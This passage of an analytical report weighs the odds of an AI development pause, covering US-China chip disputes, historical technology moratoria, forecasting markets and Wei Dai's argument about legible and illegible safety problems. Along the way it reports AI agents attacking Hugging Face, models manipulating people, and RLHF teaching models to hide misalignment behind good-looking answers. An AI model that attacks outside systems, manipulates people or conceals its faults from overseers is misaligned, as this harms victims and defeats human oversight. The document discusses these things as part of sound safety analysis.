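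The strongest sign that China is interested in bargaining comes from the dispute over chips. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," says Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She was explaining why Xi values good relations with Trump, and did not claim that Xi wants to slow AI. But if Chinese leaders badly want the controls to stop, the United States has something to offer in return for a limit on AI development. China might also benefit from a joint pause because it is behind. A pause would stop the United States from extending its lead, and Chinese companies would be giving up a race they might expect to lose.

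Being behind can also make a limit less attractive, because a pause might preserve the American lead. Roussel and colleagues found in their model that a trailing rival has less reason to accept such a pause. Military planners have a further reason to resist. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an opponent does. He was describing military uses, but a limit on frontier models could restrict the systems those uses depend on.

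American politicians add to the difficulty by combining limits with export controls. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements while also using export controls. An American supporter of a pause would value the controls because they make it harder for China to overtake the United States while American companies wait. Chinese officials could reasonably see the combination as an attempt to keep their country behind. The latest restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the timing will not have reassured them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

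Washington could relax its export controls in exchange for a verified limit, but each side would take a risk. Chips sold under the agreement would still be in China if it collapsed, and would make a breakout faster. China could reorganise its industry around American chips and then lose access to them again. The offer may also be losing value. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own supply, though he thinks they are many years behind.

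The Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before a January deadline for their trade truce.

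## How likely a coordinated pause is

The likelihood of a pause depends on what kind it is. One company has already voluntarily delayed its own training for a few weeks. A compulsory pause in one country would need a new law or order. An agreement between the United States and China would need two competing governments to change policy together. People usually estimate the chance of such events either by looking at how earlier attempts to halt a technology turned out or by listing the conditions the event requires and combining their probabilities.

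### Earlier attempts to halt a technology

In each of these cases people held back a technology, at least for a while.

| Case | Who had to stop | Profit at stake | Ease of detection | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Academic laboratories in several countries | Almost none yet | Low, though scientists publish their results | Biologists' own worries | About seven months, 1974–75 |
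| Nuclear test moratorium | Three states | Little commercial, great military value | High above ground, low for small underground tests | Fear of fallout | Nearly three years, 1958–61 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The same three states, then many others | As above | High for the tests it bans | Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | In force since 1963 |
| European halt to approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops | Seed companies and farmers | Large | High | Food scandals and public distrust | More than five years, 1998–2004 |
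| US pause in gain-of-function funding | Laboratories with federal grants | Little | High for grants, low for private work | Laboratory accidents | Three years, 2014–17 |
| Restraint on human germline editing | Any capable laboratory or clinic | Small so far | Low | New gene-editing tools | Since 2015, with one known breach |
| German nuclear phase-out | A few power companies | Large | Very high | The Fukushima accident | From 2011, with the last reactors closing in 2023 |

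In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. The moratorium is an encouraging example of rivals cooperating, but those rivals were academics. Genentech, the first big company to build on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

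The gain-of-function pause had a narrower reach. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Laboratories abroad and those with private money could continue. Scientists had been arguing about these experiments since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, but officials acted only after several accidents at federal laboratories. They lifted the pause in December 2017, once they had a process for reviewing proposals. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end when a similar administrative condition is met.

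Germline editing makes changes to human embryos that their descendants would inherit. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the technique was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. His experiment needed only a small team, and the public learned of it only after the twins were born. Training a frontier AI model now takes far more equipment than his experiment did, but the amount needed for any given capability keeps falling.

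Public opposition has stopped technologies more profitable than these. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, after mad cow disease and other food scandals unrelated to genetic modification had undermined trust in regulators. Germany's government had extended the lives of its nuclear reactors only months before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. It shut the oldest ones within days of the accident, and parliament voted for a complete phase-out in less than four months. Campaigners had campaigned against nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out. Both halts were regional. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and France kept its reactors. Germany could accept that because it still benefited from closing its own reactors, whereas a country that stopped training frontier models would still face the danger from models built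 elsewhere.

Limits on nuclear testing are the closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The halt was not binding, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a large series that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. France and China did not sign, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

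If governments treated AI the same way, they would limit the largest training runs, which leave physical traces, and allow whatever they could not check. Algorithmic research and the use of existing models to speed it up would then continue. Such an agreement would be an achievement, as the 1963 treaty was in protecting people from fallout, but it might slow the race much less than its supporters hoped.

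An AI pause looks harder to agree on than the 1963 test ban treaty in two respects. Foreign instruments cannot detect a training run as they could an atmospheric explosion, and companies sell AI but never sold nuclear tests. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the Cold War. But each side would have a selfish reason to pause, because superintelligence might destroy its own developer, whereas a nuclear test rarely threatened the country that carried it out. The 1963 treaty came nine years after the American test of 1954 that made fallout a worldwide issue, and AI developers may not give governments that long.

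The table contains only cases that ended in some restraint, because people who want to show that a halt is possible look for halts. A fairer list would include the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. It would also include the US government's attempt in the 1990s to limit cryptography, which Homeland Security Newswire mentions alongside Asilomar. That attempt failed, and strong encryption is now standard on phones. Another case is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on an enormous scale. Outsiders learned the extent of the violation mainly from defectors.

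The missing cases matter because seven successes in ten attempts would be a 70% success rate, while seven in seventy would be 10%. There is no agreed list of attempts, and omissions can bias the success rate downward as well as upward, since a technology that people quietly abandoned early may never have attracted a campaign. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) uses past arms control agreements as analogies for an AI treaty. This is a sensible way to learn how to design a treaty, but it can't show how often such efforts succeed.

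### Multiplying the conditions

Precedent gives no number, so a forecaster can try to build one. A pause agreed between the United States and China requires at least four things: the United States is willing, China is willing, both accept a workable method of verification, and they reach agreement before the systems they want to prevent exist. If each has a 50% chance and none affects the others, the chance of all four is

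0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. Somebody who considers each condition a coin toss should therefore think a pause quite unlikely.

But these conditions do affect one another. The correct calculation uses the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have already been met:

P(pause) = P(U) × P(C | U) × P(V | U, C) × P(T | U, C, V)

U stands for American willingness, C for Chinese willingness, V for verification and T for agreement in time. The vertical bar means "given". So P(C | U) is the chance that China would be willing if the United States already was, which is probably higher than the chance that China is willing today. Suppose the first probability is 30% and the others, each given those before it, are 60%, 70% and 80%. Then

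0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

The result is about 10%, even though the first condition is much less likely than a coin toss.

The main virtue of this method is that it makes a forecaster's assumptions easy to challenge. It also shows where effort would help most. Raising American willingness from 30% to 40% would lift the result from 10.1% to 13.4%, while raising the chance of agreement in time from 80% to 90% would lift it only to 11.3%. A ten-point increase helps most when applied to the least likely condition, provided the increases are equally hard to achieve.

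The inputs are still guesses, and small errors multiply. The true answer is 20% if all four are ten points too low, and 4% if all four are ten points too high. A forecaster can also unintentionally lower the result by listing more conditions. Eight conditions at 80% each give 17%, and almost any event looks unlikely if a forecaster divides it into enough steps and forgets to raise the later probabilities. The list also assumes a single route to a pause. A pause might happen without Chinese willingness if the United States and its allies adopted one and forced others to comply, so the probability of that would have to be added.

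The most serious error comes from a shared cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major AI incident. If it happens, each of the four conditions has an 80% chance, and if it does not, each has a 20% chance. Every condition still has a 50% chance overall, exactly as in the first calculation. But the chance of all four is now

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21

That is more than three times the original 6%. Almost all of it comes from scenarios with an incident, where all four conditions become likely together. Asking four experts about one condition each and multiplying their answers would miss this effect.

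An incident would probably not do much to speed up the technical side of verification, which depends on chips and network taps that engineers haven't finished. If verification stays at 50% with or without an incident, the chance of a pause falls to 13%, still about twice the naive figure. The kind of incident also matters, because one could move the two governments in opposite directions. A model that broke into foreign networks might frighten the country that built it and convince its rival that it needed one too. If an incident raised American willingness from 20% to 80% and lowered Chinese willingness from 80% to 20%, with the other two conditions fixed at 50%, the chance of a pause would be 4%, below the naive figure.

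### Forecasts of a company's delay

In March 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons (*Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, 2024). On 30 June 2025 its 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. A pause of any length would have counted, according to Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money.

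The betting exchange Kalshi set an easier test. Under the rules in *AIPAUSE*, its market pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, "or any other AI research, for safety reasons". On 8 June 2026, the price implied a 13% chance of this happening before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That pause appears to meet the market's payout conditions as written.

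An event with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight, so one surprise does not show that the traders were careless. They could hardly have known in June that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face in July. The attack is a small example of a shared cause, since it made a pause look necessary to OpenAI's managers and acceptable to the public in the same few weeks.

Traders then began to consider pauses much more likely. On 10 October, those on Polymarket, another betting exchange, put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Polymarket's post did not define a pause, and the definition could have decided the bet. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay before the month ended, but smaller-scale research continued, so traders could have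 disagreed about whether this was a pause or a change of schedule.

Manifold's market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* had an even looser definition, since a delayed product release would count if the company gave safety as the main reason. It stood at 25% on 9 May 2026, apparently with three traders, so the figure reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

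All these questions are about one company acting alone. On a related Metaculus question that came closer to coordination, forecasters gave a 10% chance that three or more frontier laboratories would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. Such a statement would be a much weaker step than several companies halting their training on condition that the others do the same. OpenAI's August pause made another short delay by one company easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence that rivals will stop together.

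### The chance of a national pause

None of the forecasts above covers a compulsory pause in a single country. An agreement with China would require the United States to limit its own companies, so a compulsory pause for American companies by a given date is at least as likely as such an agreement being in force by then. If there is a 10% chance of an agreement and a further 3% chance that the United States imposes a pause alone, the total chance of a compulsory pause for American companies is 13%.

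The second figure is invented. There are reasons to keep it small: a government that would join a mutual pause may refuse to stop alone, and President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, can veto bills until January 2029. But a national pause doesn't need China's consent or international inspectors, and Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how quickly one government can reverse its policy after an accident. If the United States does pause alone before 2029, it will probably be after something has gone badly wrong.

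### Forecasts of a US–China agreement

The most detailed personal forecast comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *My AI Opinions*, online by June 2026, he estimates that if the United States wanted a pause immediately and approached China to negotiate one, there would be a 15% chance of reaching a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. In favour, he notes that Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI's risks and that almost any delay helps the country that is behind. Against that, he cites China experts in Washington who regard China as a very poor negotiating partner, and he expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. He adds that verification schemes could have unnoticed flaws, or that national leaders might not trust them.

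Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to such a pause before AI reaches what he calls the point of no return, when humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This figure is higher than 15%, even though it does not assume that the United States is willing, because it covers a longer period. That leaves time for a new US government, a growing sense that AI is becoming too powerful, or a "warning shot", which he defines as a disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks scared them about terrorism. He gives a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return.

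His figures of 50% for a warning shot and 40% for an agreement imply that he expects a warning shot to make an agreement much more likely. Suppose the chance of an agreement without a warning shot were 15%. The chance with one would then have to be 65%, because 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.40. He does not give this breakdown, and the 15% comes from his other question. But a reader who doubts that a disaster would bring Washington and Beijing together, rather than setting them against each other, should put the chance of an agreement well below 40%.

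The pause Alexander has in mind involves mutual monitoring of data centres and a slow, agreed rate of training, which this report would call a slowdown. He is less optimistic about a complete stop because he expects technical progress to eventually make it too easy for small groups to race ahead. He also warns that an agreement with "Pause AI" in its title would probably be a mediocre compromise. An agreement that politicians call a pause is therefore more likely than one that would satisfy him.

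Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* resolves positively if, before 1 January 2034, governments adopt a binding or enforced halt to, or strict limits on, training or deploying frontier systems beyond a defined threshold. They must back it with real enforcement, such as chip controls, inspections or penalties. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all take part, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing the moratorium against countries outside it, so the question could resolve positively without China's agreement. The market stood at 23% on 25 March 2026, apparently with nine traders betting play money, so it deserves little weight on its own.

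To compare forecasts with different deadlines, we can convert each into an average yearly chance:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1 ÷ n)

P is the chance over the whole period and n is the number of years. The Manifold figure of 23% over about 7.8 years gives 3.3% a year. Alexander thinks the point of no return will most likely come in the late 2030s or early 2040s. If we take 2040, his 40% over about 14 years gives 3.6% a year. The near agreement is partly luck, since the events differ and he may have a wide range of dates in mind. But forecasts of 40% and 23% need not reflect disagreement about how likely a pause is next year.

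In practice, the yearly chance of a coordinated pause will vary. It should be higher after a major incident or under a president who wants to negotiate, and lower while Trump remains opposed.

Alexander also warns against simply multiplying the chance of a pause by the danger it would avert. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. If there were a 40% chance of a pause and a pause removed the danger, that calculation would lower his estimate to 12%, but he leaves it near 20%. Pauses are more likely in worlds where AI advances slowly and gives plenty of warning, and in those worlds alignment research is also more likely to succeed without a pause. He also thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

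## Legible and illegible problems

Making overlooked safety problems visible requires much less agreement than a coordinated pause. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, makes the fullest argument for this approach. Forethought, a research group that interviewed him in June 2026, says he is known for his work on cryptography and his long-standing contributions to AI safety.

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, divides safety problems into two kinds. Legible problems are "obvious or understandable" to company leaders and government policymakers, who are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, while the problems appear unsolved based on the information they have. Illegible problems are "obscure or hard to understand, or in a common cognitive blind spot", so there is a high risk that leaders and policymakers will deploy the AI or allow its deployment with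 the problems unsolved. Dai notes that legibility is a spectrum and that he uses two categories to keep the explanation simple.

His definition combines what leaders understand with what they do about it. It doesn't cover leaders who understand a problem and deploy the system anyway, and several critics of the post start their arguments from such leaders.

### Hidden from whom

A problem can be legible even if it is unsolved. Companies know that users can trick models into answering harmful requests (jailbreaking), and an executive needs no technical training to see why that matters. Researchers might also solve an illegible problem but never get the solution into a product, because nobody in charge sees what it is for. Dai gives this as a reason to explain obscure problems before trying to solve them.

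A neglected problem isn't necessarily illegible. Suppose a model refuses to help build a weapon when asked in English but often agrees when asked in a language with few speakers. Any official could easily understand the fault, yet few people might work on it because the market is small. Leaders can also understand a problem and dispute it. An executive may follow the argument that a misaligned superintelligence would seize power and still think such a takeover very unlikely.

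Some problems are easy to understand but hard to measure. Leaders can understand the question of whether AI systems can suffer, for example, but they couldn't tell whether a company had answered it. Dai points out in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, that the answer may depend on understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard philosophical problem.

Whether a problem is legible depends on who is considering it. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gives the example of gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over their work and decisions. Some readers of the paper on this idea found the problem obvious, while others thought the danger would disappear once researchers had solved alignment.

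Dai criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for focusing on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, which is clear to its own staff but not to the public. If the institute convinced the public and somebody then announced an alignment breakthrough, the public would see no further reason to hold back superintelligence, although many other problems would remain.

Another commenter suggests four reasons leaders may fail to see a problem. It may affect only future systems, take many steps of reasoning to explain, or conflict with a mistaken assumption about existing systems. It may also be emotionally or politically inconvenient, in which case a clearer explanation might not help much.

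### Problems on Dai's list

Dai at first declined to give examples. He expected that if he named a problem most people couldn't see, they would decide it wasn't real rather than recognise it as hidden. But many readers asked, and five days later he published a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025). He grouped the problems into philosophical problems, flaws in particular ideas about ethics and alignment, dangers from the interaction between human nature and AI design, and questions of strategy.

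**AI philosophical competence.** An AI that writes excellent code may still reason badly about questions whose answers nobody can check. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith explains why this could matter for safety. People use philosophy to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Someone who is sure that cruelty is wrong, for example, must still decide whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. Advanced AIs will face many such cases, some too complicated for people to understand. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of this reasoning. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

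Developers cannot easily train AIs to do philosophy well, because philosophical answers generally can't be verified. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this the biggest part of the challenge, though he thinks it reasonably likely that AIs will do good philosophy anyway.

Dai considers it enormously risky to build an AI that accepts correction (a "corrigible" one) and leave the philosophy until later. AI could speed up technological progress and so raise many urgent philosophical questions about how to use the new technology. AIs could help people explore the arguments, but the number of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially, and there might soon be more than anyone could read in time. People would be tempted to let the AIs decide, and those who decided for themselves could easily get it wrong.

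**Manipulation.** Everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't brainwash people, but it's much less clear where ordinary persuasion becomes manipulation. Carlsmith describes an AI that can predict how a person will respond to anything it tells them. It can't settle whether some way of influencing the person is acceptable just by asking them, because it knows that one wording will get a yes and another a no. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs ended up systematically manipulating humanity.

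Dai suspects that human morality often comes from status games that amplify random aspects of people's values, with frightening results. If so, an AI that faithfully served those values would serve whatever the games had produced. The subject is awkward to raise because, as Dai notes elsewhere, nobody wants to admit to holding a moral view to gain status.

**The low value of short pauses.** Dai thinks AI could go wrong in many separate ways, so a long pause may be worth far more than several short ones. Suppose a good outcome requires solutions to four independent problems. Each has a 20% chance of a solution after a two-year pause, 40% after four years, 60% after six and 80% after eight. The chance of solving all four is

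0.2⁴ ≈ 0.2%, 0.4⁴ ≈ 3%, 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%, 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

after two, four, six and eight years respectively. The first two years of the pause achieve almost nothing, while the last two add 28 percentage points. If he is right, a politician who supports a pause of a few months as a first step may overestimate how much safety it buys.

Dai writes that some of his problems have become more visible over the years, perhaps partly because of his efforts, but he doesn't specify which. One clear candidate from his list is the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously. By 2026, OpenAI and many AI company employees were saying publicly how hard it is to slow down alone. Manipulation is partly visible. Proposals for testing models have included it since at least 2023, but testing whether a model can manipulate people doesn't show where manipulation begins.

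The problem of AI philosophical competence has made less progress toward legibility. In November 2025, Dai described it as still largely illegible, and the only professional philosopher he knew of on an AI company's staff was Amanda Askell. He compares this to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. Carlsmith's essay, published two months after Dai's list, is a small sign of change because Carlsmith works at a leading company.

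### The argument and a timeline

The news that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic prompted Dai's argument. Dai had often asked for more philosophers to work on alignment, and was puzzled that the appointment made him feel bad. He concluded that he had really wanted them to work on the hidden problems. His argument has three premises:

1. Leaders hold back an AI system while they can see that a serious safety problem is unsolved.
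2. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

If all three are true, work on highly visible problems may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or may even make one more likely. Dai compares such work to work on AI capabilities, which also brings deployment closer. Making a hidden problem visible gives leaders a new reason to delay deployment. Dai considers successfully making a problem visible "almost as good as solving it".

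Suppose companies will be able to build a powerful system in year 4, and researchers will solve a visible problem in year 6 and a hidden one in year 7. Leaders who wait only for the visible problem to be solved will deploy the system in year 6, a year too early. If extra researchers help solve the visible problem by year 4, leaders will deploy then, three years too early. If the extra researchers instead make the hidden problem visible, leaders will wait until both problems are solved in year 7.

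The table adds what happens if leaders deploy as soon as they can, regardless of any problem.

| | Year of deployment | Years in use with the visible problem unsolved | Years in use with the hidden problem unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders wait for visible problems** | | | |
| No extra work | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Visible problem solved by year 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Hidden problem made visible | 7 | 0 | 0 |
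| **Leaders never wait** | | | |
| No extra work | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Visible problem solved by year 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Hidden problem made visible | 4 | 2 | 3 |

When leaders never wait, solving the visible problem sooner removes two dangerous years and has no downside. Making the hidden problem visible then helps only if it persuades more researchers to work on a solution.

Somebody who is unsure how leaders will behave can combine the two halves of the table. Let h be the chance that they wait, and suppose a year of exposure to the hidden problem is k times as harmful as a year of exposure to the visible one. Solving the visible problem early is worthwhile if

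2 × (1 − h) > 2 × k × h, or h < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

If the two problems are equally harmful, working on the visible one is worthwhile as long as leaders are less than 50% likely to wait. If the hidden problem is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20%. So the argument against working on visible problems holds only if leaders are fairly cautious or the hidden problem is much worse. Counting years is crude, though, because two extra years of exposure might make little difference if a hidden problem could cause an irreversible disaster on the first day.

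### Whether leaders hold back

A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* named the first premise "the halt assumption" and doubted it. He observed that alignment was visibly unsolved, yet nobody powerful was moving to stop AI development. In 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler.

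Leaders may also understand a risk and accept it. Another commenter expected competitive pressure to lead companies to deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. With enough rivals, at least one may deploy the system even if most would hold it back. If five companies can build it and each independently has an 80% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

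Dai replies by suggesting that the argument consider only problems "actually likely to gate deployment", meaning those that companies do fix before they release a model, rather than all legible problems. His examples include a model that expresses a desire for human extinction or helps terrorists make biological weapons on request. This preserves the reasoning, but the argument then casts doubt on far less safety work. A commenter points out that it might not apply to the work Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do, which was to help design Claude's character and the written specification for its behaviour. The commenter thinks Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to slow down over a mediocre specification, so without Carlsmith the world would get dangerous AI just as soon, with a worse specification.

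One participant in the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* makes a harsher version of the objection. He has lost faith in making leaders understand anything that it isn't profitable for them to understand. He argues that a chief executive who became worried enough to slow down would face pressure from investors and might lose the job, or the company might lose to its rivals. The participant would rather reduce the companies' power from outside.

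Dai is unsure how much of the trouble comes from conflicting interests and how much from mistakes, and he mostly works on the mistakes. Another participant replies that a loss of control would also kill or sideline the people running the companies, so they would gladly accept any solution they were offered. That is plausible for human extinction but much less so for concentration of power, which might benefit them. The claim about investors is also weaker now, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay.

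What the leading companies did in 2026 supports a weak version of the halt assumption. They sometimes see a problem and choose to wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did when it postponed a training run. But most of the year's delays lasted, or are scheduled to last, weeks or a couple of months, and they concerned problems the companies expected to make progress on in that time.

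Leaders also seem willing to proceed without fully solving a problem. OpenAI cut off its models' internet access before resuming the training it had stopped in September. This makes it harder for a misbehaving agent to reach outside targets, but it doesn't remove whatever made the agent misbehave. The precaution may have been sensible, but it also illustrates a weakness in the premise, because leaders need only believe they have dealt with a problem to proceed.

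The clearest evidence against the assumption that leaders would halt is Anthropic's February decision to drop its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, leaders would be least likely to wait in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

None of this tests the assumption in the case that matters most to Dai, which is whether leaders would refuse to *deploy* a superintelligence. That is still unknown because nobody has one. OpenAI's leaders have warned publicly that people could lose control of superintelligence, but their company continues to develop more capable models. That counts against the idea that leaders will stop *development* over a visible problem. In the 2025 discussion, a participant who shared the worry about rushed releases observed that the models then on sale weren't that dangerous. A company could reasonably release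 such a model and still hold back a later one, or it could get used to releasing models with known faults.

Suppose leaders will wait for a visible problem to be solved, but for no more than two months. In the timeline, they would then deploy two months into year 4, 22 months before the visible problem is solved. Solving it by year 4 would bring deployment forward by only two months and would spare people the 22 months of exposure, so on these numbers work on the visible problem is clearly worthwhile. Making the hidden problem visible would achieve nothing by itself, because leaders would already be waiting as long as they were willing to. It would help only if a second visible problem persuaded them to wait longer, or persuaded a government to make them wait.

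Dai's estimates make patience even more important. In *Wei Dai's Shortform* he argues that defending people against AI-powered manipulation may first require understanding how philosophical reasoning works, which could take several decades. He thinks at least one of three problems (AI welfare, concentration of power and manipulation) probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause of perhaps that length. If the hidden problem in the timeline needed 30 years instead of 7, leaders would have to hold back a finished system for 26 years. No company did anything close to that in 2026. A sceptic in the same thread adds that some of these problems have gone unsolved for centuries, so even a pause of decades might not be enough. If leaders insisted on a solution before deploying, the delay could become a permanent ban in practice.

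### Problems that become visible anyway

Even if leaders wait, someone has to judge what they would have noticed without help. One commenter found Dai's argument familiar and traced it to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy a transformative AI and doing its best to handle the alignment problems, and asked how technical research done now could improve its plan.

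On this view, many researchers who seem to be working on visible problems are preparing for ones that executives will notice only later. They expect the dangers to become more obvious as AI improves, and think it's more useful to have a solution ready than to spend years persuading people. The commenter says the release of ChatGPT and news reports of psychosis linked to chatbots had already made the dangers more obvious. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a stronger example, since it made governments as well as researchers concerned about AI agents misbehaving.

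Suppose leaders in the timeline would notice the hidden problem in year 5 on their own. They would then wait for its solution in year 7, so a campaign that alerted them in year 3 would not change the deployment date. Such a campaign is valuable for problems that will still be hidden when leaders decide whether to deploy. Dai reasonably expects some philosophical problems to be among these. A model that gives a million people subtly bad ethical advice may never cause anything that looks like an incident, unlike one that attacks a company and leaves victims and evidence.

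### Visible problems as stepping stones

Dai anticipates an objection from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, that progress on a hidden problem sometimes requires solving a visible one first. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to develop. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kinds they prefer. This addresses a visible problem, the misbehaviour of current models. But researchers may need the knowledge and skills it provides before they can attempt scalable alignment, the problem of aligning AI whose work is too complex for people to judge.

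Suppose the last three years of work on the hidden problem can't begin until researchers have solved the visible one. If they solve the visible problem in year 6, they will solve the hidden one in year 9, so leaders who wait only for the visible problem to be solved will deploy three years too early. If extra work lets researchers solve the visible problem in year 4, they will solve the hidden one in year 7, and leaders will deploy in year 4, still three years too early. So if the dependence is complete, solving the visible problem sooner no longer does any harm. If leaders would deploy in year 4 regardless, the extra work shortens the period with the hidden problem unsolved from five years to three.

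Dai questions how strong the dependence is and how promising the existing approaches to scalable alignment are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are problems even less legible than scalable alignment that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano's point seems weak for some of these problems, since it's hard to see why studying how status affects morality would have to wait until a chatbot has been trained to be polite. His point is stronger for manipulation, because researchers can learn a lot from watching how real models influence people.

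A related objection, from the commenter who defended Carlsmith's work, is that the most valuable safety research will happen just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in experiments and test solutions. By then, those problems will be highly legible and therefore easier to solve. Dai compares problems on the assumption that they are equally tractable, but in practice legible problems tend to be more tractable.

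### Whether visible progress makes hidden problems worse

According to other participants in the discussion, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticizes work on visible problems for a different reason. He worries less about it making leaders overconfident and more about the usual solutions making the hidden problems worse. RLHF is his central example too. Raters reward answers that look good, so a model may learn to produce answers that look good but aren't. The visible faults disappear, and the remaining ones are harder to find.

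*RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* (2024) argues similarly that RLHF both advances AI and covers up misalignment. It adds that people could not meaningfully rate an AI's actions in a conflict with another AI, because they would have to judge, in a contest designed to confuse, whether the AI was harming the enemy or bystanders.

If Wentworth is right, the damage doesn't depend on the halt assumption. Suppose training that hides faults delays the solution to the hidden problem from year 7 to year 8. If leaders deploy in year 4 regardless, people are exposed to that problem for four years instead of three. However, researchers can keep and study versions of a model from before the training, so the faults can remain visible to them. The objection also applies only to some methods. Better protection against the theft of model weights, for instance, solves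 a visible problem without teaching a model to look good.

The same exchange includes a more general doubt about Dai's reasoning. His argument makes work that directly improves safety look bad only because he expects other people to respond badly to it, and the usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good". Dai replies that the case against capabilities research has the same structure, since a more capable AI also does no harm until somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The parallel is fair, but both cases still depend mainly on how leaders are likely to respond.

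### Problems that are only partly visible

Dai argues that work on solving a problem can quickly change from helpful to harmful once somebody makes the problem legible, if other problems remain hidden. Organisations should then be ready to change direction rather than continue work just because they have already started it.

That advice depends on the simplification that Dai acknowledges. Suppose leaders have a 30% chance of holding back a system over a partly understood problem. A technical team that produces a convincing partial solution might raise this to 60% by showing that the problem is real and that waiting could lead to a solution. A commenter suggests that trying to solve a half-visible problem is probably a good way to make it more visible, and work on solving such problems does often help explain them. Dai's warning applies best to problems that leaders already understand, where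 more research only removes their reason to wait.

### Whether obscure problems matter less

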